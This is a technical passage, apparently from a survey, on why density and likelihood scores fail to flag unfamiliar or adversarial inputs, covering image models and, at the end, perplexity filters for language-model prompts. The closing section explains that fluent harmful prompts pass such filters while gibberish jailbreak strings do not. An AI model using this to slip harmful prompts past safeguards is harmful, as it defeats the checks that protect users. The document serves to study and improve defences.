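The KL divergence measures how badly the model describes Q, while the entropy H(Q) measures how spread out Q is and doesn't depend on the model. A simple dataset has low entropy, which can outweigh a poor fit.

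In the earlier example of a bell curve P and a Q with half its spread, samples from Q scored on average 0.375 nats higher than samples from P under the true density of P. That gap is the difference in entropy, 0.693 nats, minus the divergence, 0.318 nats. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also show when a higher average means that most individual inputs score higher. By Chebyshev's inequality, if the average score difference between an unfamiliar and an ordinary input is at least five times its standard deviation, the unfamiliar input scores higher in at least 96 percent of pairs.

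This also explains why ratios tend to work. Subtracting the score of a background model r removes the entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log \hat p(x) - \log r(x)] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,r) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\hat p)$$

However, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem didn't estimate either term for real images, because estimating entropy in high dimensions is very hard. The entropy of continuous data also depends on the coordinates, so the claim that CIFAR-10 has higher entropy than SVHN applies to their pixel representations. If P and Q don't overlap, the divergence for a perfect model is infinite and the likelihood it assigns to Q must collapse. Trained models don't show this collapse, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that model error may be part of the problem.

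The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Model error gives house numbers some density, and because their entropy is low, even a tiny error is enough for them to score highly. Imagine a model that describes CIFAR-10 perfectly but gives one billionth of its probability to house numbers, which it also describes perfectly. This error adds only about a billionth of a bit per training image to the average loss, so training would never remove it, and nobody would ever see the model generate a house number. Yet a house number would score only 30 bits lower than under a model devoted entirely to house numbers. If house numbers are simpler than CIFAR-10 images by anything like the 3,300 bits that separated their scores under Glow, they would still score far higher than CIFAR-10 images.

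*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) describes the same situation in terms of dimension. An image's local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which it can vary under the model. If a model puts a little probability on a surface with few dimensions, the density there is very high because the probability occupies so little volume. For example, if a group of images can vary by about 0.01 instead of 1 in 100 directions, its log-density rises by about 460 nats. Cutting the group's total probability to a billionth lowers its log-density by only 21 nats.

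Their detector therefore uses two thresholds. It rejects an input if the likelihood is low, or if the likelihood is high but the local dimension is low. Local dimension, like file size, measures how simple an image is, and it can be estimated from the fitted model at a single image. Entropy is a property of a whole dataset, which an operator who sees one input doesn't have.

### The repairs compared on one flow

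Most of these repairs came from work on the same few collections of small images, often on the pairs of datasets that had revealed the problem. The typicality test, the complexity score and the image results for WAIC all rely on such pairs. Ren and colleagues also tested their ratio on bacterial DNA. A designer who already knows that images of house numbers score too high can easily find a correction that lowers their scores. Testing the correction on pairs that the likelihood already handled well is more informative.

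Kim and Yoon made this comparison with a residual flow and included their own entropy-based repair, SPEM. It adds random noise to each input before the flow scores it. Inputs that look less like the training images get more noise, which raises their entropy and lowers their likelihood. SPEM measures this resemblance by extracting features from each image with a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, then taking the input's highest cosine similarity to any training image. The table gives the AUROC for eight of their ten pairs.

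| Trained on | Tested on | Likelihood | Complexity | Typicality | Ratio | SPEM | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.851 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.733 | 0.878 | 0.795 | 0.936 | 0.953 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.949 | 0.446 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.363 | 0.702 | 0.983 | 0.989 |
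| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.770 | 0.972 | 0.921 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.608 | 0.183 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.969 | 0.087 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The three older repairs all help with house numbers, but each makes detection worse on other pairs of datasets. For a flow trained on MNIST and tested on images of clothes, plain likelihood was nearly perfect, while the complexity score and the ratio both did worse than guessing. An operator can't tell which score to trust without knowing whether unfamiliar inputs will be simpler or more complex than the training data.

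SPEM does well throughout, but the similarity measure without any flow matched or beat it on nine of the ten pairs, and Kim and Yoon say they don't claim that SPEM surpasses this measure. When they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise, the results stayed about the same. The detection therefore seems to come from the ResNet features, with the flow mostly converting the amount of noise back into a score.

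Kim and Yoon tried to show that the flow contributes to SPEM's performance. They replaced the similarities with random numbers that separated the datasets only moderately. For a flow trained on images of house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, SPEM then reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.759 for the random numbers alone. But the flow's likelihood alone already achieves 0.997 on this pair, so adding the random numbers made detection worse. SPEM's theory about entropy may still be right, but its detection results are better evidence for pretrained features than for likelihood.

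### Likelihood in the features of a pretrained network

If the choice of coordinates matters as much as Le Lan and Dinh argue, one response is to choose better ones. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* fits a diffusion model to the features that a pretrained network, or encoder, computes from each image, and applies the ordinary density rule to those features. Its tests go beyond the usual dataset pairs, with ImageNet as the training distribution and unfamiliar images from four other collections, including textures and photographs of plants and animals.

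The table gives results averaged over the four collections. The last column is the share of unfamiliar images that the density rule wrongly accepts when α is 5 percent.

| Encoder | Encoder trained with labels | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, nearest neighbours | Accepted at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | No | 0.638 | 0.666 | 80% |
| DINO | No | 0.872 | 0.873 | 57% |
| DINOv2 | No | 0.932 | 0.931 | 32% |
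| ResNet-50d | Yes | 0.832 | 0.897 | 67% |
| ViT | Yes | 0.952 | 0.925 | 23% |

Likelihood can work when it is computed on suitable features, but the choice of encoder matters far more than the choice of density model. With features from MAE, the AUROC for one of the four collections was 0.414, which means that likelihood again tended to rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones. With most encoders, a simple distance to the nearest training examples did about as well as likelihood or better. The paper also found that diffusion models that fitted the DINOv2 features more accurately were better at detecting unfamiliar images, as one would expect if estimation error were the remaining problem in that space.

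A test on medical images gave similar results. The training images showed healthy tissue, and tumours were treated as unfamiliar. With an encoder trained on tissue images, the AUROC was 0.894, but the rule still accepted 45 percent of tumour images at an α of 5 percent. With DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs, the AUROC was only 0.613.

These encoders bring in knowledge from outside the density model's training data. ViT learned from a much larger version of ImageNet, and DINOv2 from 142 million images, so pictures that are new to the density model may be familiar to the encoder. Encoders also discard information, and if two images have the same features, no score computed from those features can separate them. An attacker could look for a harmful image whose features resemble those of an ordinary one.

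### Tables of measurements instead of images

The reversal seems to be much rarer outside images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested a normalizing flow on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public anomaly-detection benchmark. Each row in these datasets is a list of measurements, usually fewer than 100. The researchers trained the flow on half the normal rows and tested it on the remaining normal rows and all the anomalies.

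Plain likelihood had a mean AUROC of 0.858, the highest of the 14 methods they compared. It ranked in the top two on 40 percent of the datasets and ninth or lower on only 6 percent. But they chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC on these same datasets, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

Kim and colleagues' claim that reversals are rare also depends on how they define one. They count a failure only if most other methods beat the flow and each of those does so by more than a set margin. On the yeast dataset, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, so anomalies usually scored higher than normal rows. This didn't count, because only seven of the 13 other methods did better, one of them by just 0.0002. The rule is meant to separate faults of the model from datasets that are hard for every method, and most of the other methods did fall below 0.5 on yeast too. But it can also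 exclude a large failure relative to all the other methods because a single one beat the flow only barely. The high average is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on how a reversal is defined.

Kim and colleagues attribute the better results on tabular data than on images to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between features. Few dimensions can't be the whole explanation. Suppose ordinary rows follow a standard normal distribution in ten dimensions, and anomalies have the same centre but half the standard deviation. Even a perfect density model would have an AUROC of 0.02. The good results probably also reflect the kinds of anomalies in these datasets. A faulty machine or a fraudulent payment often has an extreme value in some feature, which a density rule can detect.

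## Trials of density-based rejectors on adversarial inputs

Attackers can change tactics in response to a new detector, whereas the anomalies in a public benchmark stay the same. What we can conclude from a trial therefore depends on what the attacker knew about the detector.

Suppose a researcher runs a standard attack on a classifier and counts how many of the altered images a density rule rejects. The attack fixes Q without regard to the rule, so the trial only measures whether this attack's typical changes are unusual. They usually are, because ordinary attacks leave the data manifold. But the operator needs to know how the rule performs under the worst Q an attacker can find, and an attacker who knows about the rule can look for inputs that the classifier gets wrong and the rule accepts. The detection rate from the standard attack is only an upper limit on the rate against such an attacker.

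Early detectors failed against attackers who took them into account, and in 2017 Song and colleagues cited work that bypassed all the earlier detectors they discussed. The first figures below are therefore mainly of historical interest.

### Density in the last hidden layer

Feinman and colleagues, in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measure density in the classifier's last hidden layer. Let φ(x) be the list of values there for an input x. If the classifier assigns x to class t, the score adds up the input's similarity to every training example xᵢ of that class:

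$$\hat K(x) = \sum_{i \in t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The width σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. A training example at distance σ adds 0.37 to the score, while one at 3σ adds 0.0001. Because the score uses the predicted class, it can in principle reject an ordinary picture of a cat that the classifier labels a truck, which a density rule on pixels can't do.

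A second score measures uncertainty. The network classifies the same image 50 times with randomly chosen units switched off, and the score is the variance of its outputs. A logistic regression then combines the two scores.

Over four kinds of attack, the combined detector had an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN. The images it had to accept included copies with random noise of about the same size as the attacks, so it couldn't succeed just by reacting to noise. But the logistic regression was trained on examples from the same four attacks, an advantage a density rule normally doesn't have. The paper also gives no detection rate at a fixed α. A detector with an AUROC of 0.855 could in principle catch no attacks at an α of 5 percent, although real detectors are rarely that extreme.

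The uncertainty and density scores responded differently to one of the attacks on CIFAR-10. When the attack stopped at the first error, 83 percent of the altered images had higher uncertainty than their originals and 76 percent had lower density. When it continued well past that point, only 4 percent had higher uncertainty, but 99 percent had lower density. A confidence rule would probably have missed most of these more extreme errors, while density might have caught them. Real detection is harder than this comparison, though, because a detector never sees the original image.

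### PixelDefend

Song and colleagues present their PixelCNN's detection results as curves, without quoting a detection rate at a chosen α. The p-values worked especially well against attacks that made larger changes. Two attacks that search for small changes were harder to detect, though their p-values still differed significantly from those of clean images. The PixelCNN also detected changes that lowered an image's likelihood much more easily than changes that raised it.

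Their main defence, PixelDefend, is meant to repair images rather than reject them. It replaces each value in an image in turn with the most probable one within a fixed distance of the original, 16 brightness levels on CIFAR-10. Against attacks that changed values by up to 8 levels, the best accuracy under the strongest attack tested rose from 32 percent to 70 percent with PixelDefend.

The repaired images also provide some evidence that a classifier can mislabel images of ordinary likelihood. After repair, images from a Carlini and Wagner attack had p-values barely distinguishable from those of normal images, but a standard network still misclassified 22 percent of the repaired images. The repair is meant to make images more probable, yet it raised the network's error rate on clean images from 8 to 15 percent, perhaps because it removes details that the classifier needs.

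Song and colleagues tried to attack the complete system, but their search returned the original images unchanged. They gave several reasons to think successful attacks would be hard to find, and invited others to try. One reason was that gradients vanished in such a deep system, which explains why this search failed but doesn't show that there were no errors to find.

### Classifiers that model the image

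A separate density model has no information about where the classifier goes wrong. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, tried to remove this weakness by using one model both to classify images and to estimate density. A generative classifier estimates p(x, y), the joint density of image x and label y, and chooses the label with the highest value. If an attack causes a cat image to be classified as "dog", a good model should assign a low density to that image and label together.

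They tested three reject rules on classifiers built from VAEs:

- The marginal rule rejects an image if p(x) is too low, which is ordinary density-based rejection.
- The logit rule rejects it if p(x, y) is too low for the predicted label y.
- The KL rule rejects it if the classifier's output probabilities differ too much from those it usually gives for the predicted class. This is a form of confidence-based rejection.

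Each threshold rejects 5 percent of clean training images. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks that each rule detected, as a range over four generative classifiers. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attacker could use the classifier's gradients but didn't know about the detector.

| Images | Largest change per pixel | Marginal | Logit | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 34–58 | 52–69 | 90–93 |
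| MNIST | 0.3 | 84–98 | 92–99 | 91–92 |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplanes and frogs | 0.1 | 8–14 | 8–17 | 37–44 |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplanes and frogs | 0.2 | 33–43 | 33–44 | 33–58 |

On MNIST, the density rules did well against large changes, which are easy to see anyway. On photographs with changes of up to 0.1, the marginal rule caught only 8 to 14 percent of the errors, compared with the 5 percent that rejecting images at random would catch. The photographs were also an easy case, with only two classes. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma limited them to two because two of their generative classifiers got fewer than half the images right on the full CIFAR-10.

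The difference between density-based and confidence-based rejection was even clearer under another MNIST attack, which looks for the smallest change that succeeds. At one setting, the marginal rule detected 11 to 21 percent of the errors, while the KL rule detected 91 to 96 percent. Many of the altered digits were ambiguous, such as a 4 that now resembled a 9, so not all of them are adversarial examples in the strict sense. Confidence-based rejection is still meant to catch these ambiguous digits.

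Li, Bradshaw and Sharma also report an attack that took the reject rule into account. They found that it reduced detection but fooled the classifier less often, and concluded that it couldn't defeat the classifier and the rule together. Their comparison leaves out the most important figure, the share of all images that the classifier gets wrong and the rule accepts.

That share follows from their results for the logit rule on MNIST, with changes of up to 0.2. An attack that ignored the rule fooled one classifier on 64.5 percent of images. The rule caught 90.7 percent of these errors, so undetected errors made up about 6 percent of all images. An attack that took the rule into account fooled the classifier on only 28.8 percent of images, but the rule caught just 22.4 percent of these errors. About 22 percent of all images were therefore errors that went undetected, nearly four times the share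 for the first attack.

On images of aeroplanes and frogs, the informed attack reduced the accuracy of two classifiers to about 60 and 30 percent, while the logit rule detected about 6 and 1 percent. More than a third of the images were misclassified and undetected for the first classifier, and nearly 70 percent for the second. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma suspect that the attack had found a "hole" in the model's density, and that comparing photographs pixel by pixel approximates the data manifold poorly. If so, these inputs got past the rule because the model's density estimate was wrong, and their true density could still be low.

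They also fitted their generative classifiers to the features of a pretrained network instead of to pixels. This brought accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 to about 90 percent and made the logit rule much better at detecting uninformed attacks. They caution that an attacker with full knowledge of the system might still succeed.

### Why a good likelihood is not enough

Fetaya and colleagues used an example with a ball and shells to show that even a nearly perfect generative classifier can make undetectable errors. They also tested real models, using a version of Glow that gives each class its own region of the latent space. When they trained it on CIFAR-10 for likelihood alone, it classified only 56.8 percent of test images correctly, with a likelihood of 3.47 bits per dimension. Adding a separate penalty for wrong labels raised accuracy to 83.2 percent but made the likelihood slightly worse,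 at 3.54.

The training objective explains much of this. The loss for an image and its label splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(x,y) = -\log p(x) - \log p(y\mid x)$$

A model that ignores the label and gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, in the second part. The first part is about 10,000 bits for a CIFAR-10 image. A model trained for likelihood therefore gains far more from a slight improvement in predicting textures than from learning what the picture shows.

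For the same reason, a wrong label doesn't make an image look improbable. With ten classes, the model gives the right class a probability of 99.999 percent if that class has a log-likelihood about 14 nats higher than each of the others. The log-likelihoods of ordinary images vary by much more than this. A threshold that accepts most images with their correct labels will therefore also accept most of them with a wrong one.

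Fetaya and colleagues then attacked the combination of classifier and threshold with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients, and the boundary attack, which needs only the system's decisions. For the model with the added label penalty, the table gives the percentage of attacks that produced an undetected error within a fixed distance of the original input.

| Images | Attack | Detector ignored | Detector taken into account |
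|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 17 |
| MNIST | Boundary | 43 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 67 | 100 |

On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack defeated the detector every time, even though the threshold was very strict and rejected 21.4 percent of real test images. Someone who tested only the Carlini–Wagner attack would have concluded that the detector was excellent, even against an informed attacker.

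The MNIST results show that an attack that accounts for the detector can be weaker than one that ignores it. The boundary attack succeeded 43 percent of the time when it ignored the detector and never when it took the detector into account. An attacker who knows about the detector can still use the version that ignores it, so the system's real failure rate is at least 43 percent.

Fetaya and colleagues took pairs of real images from different classes that the model classified correctly and accepted, and blended them in varying proportions. On MNIST, the likelihood dropped between the two digits, and every blend passed the threshold for only 0.5 percent of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, every blend passed for all 1,179 pairs, and the blends had a slightly higher average likelihood than the real photographs. That higher likelihood fits the rule of thumb that images with less pixel variance get higher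 likelihoods, since an equal blend of two unrelated images has about half the variance of the originals.

To test whether the likelihoods had failed on CIFAR-10 because its images are harder to classify, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The model still classified 98 percent of the digits correctly, but its likelihoods failed on blends as they had on CIFAR-10, so good classification doesn't ensure a useful density. They attribute the failure to the large amount of variation in an image that is unrelated to its class.

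### Tests with diffusion models

Lorenz, in *Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, reports that transforming adversarial images with a diffusion model can reveal the attack. He treats this as a test of whether the images lie within the distribution the model has learned. *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024) concludes that they do not.

This agrees with the earlier evidence that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but it doesn't establish that a likelihood threshold would reject the images. An alteration can leave a recognisable trace without making an image improbable. For example, a program may be able to detect compression in a photograph, although compressed photographs are common. The result also applies only to the kinds of attack tested, and an attacker who searched within the diffusion model's distribution might leave no such trace.

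Recent evaluations of diffusion likelihood as a rejector use unfamiliar images rather than adversarial ones, so they don't measure how well the score detects inputs designed to evade it. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applies the typicality test to single images, using a bound instead of the exact likelihood. It reports significant gains for a model tested on house numbers and artificial constant images. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* got good results by computing likelihood on a pretrained network's features.

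Researchers are still developing other statistical tests for adversarial images, such as *USAD* (2026). They have also developed attacks on detectors, and *USAD* cites a 2022 paper by Bryniarski and colleagues on evading detection.

### Perplexity filters for text

The same rule applies to prompts for language models, which predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The perplexity of a prompt with N tokens w₁ to w_N is

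$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, and at 1 in 5,000 it is 5,000. The logarithm of perplexity is the text counterpart of bits per dimension. A perplexity filter rejects prompts whose perplexity exceeds a threshold set for a chosen α.

Some automated attacks on language models produce strings of unrelated word fragments. These have very high perplexity, so a filter can reject them without refusing many ordinary prompts. But a fluent harmful prompt is harmful because of what it asks for, and its wording can be as predictable as that of any other request. If fluent harmful prompts have perplexities typical of ordinary prompts, the filter will reject about the same share α of both.

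Perplexity can also mislead on harmless text. Part numbers, computer code and languages that were rare in the training data can all have high perplexity, so people who use them may be refused much more often than the overall α suggests. A page that repeats a single word passes the filter because its perplexity is very low once the model has picked up the pattern, even though hardly anybody writes such a page. A plain grey square scores well under an image model for much the same reason.
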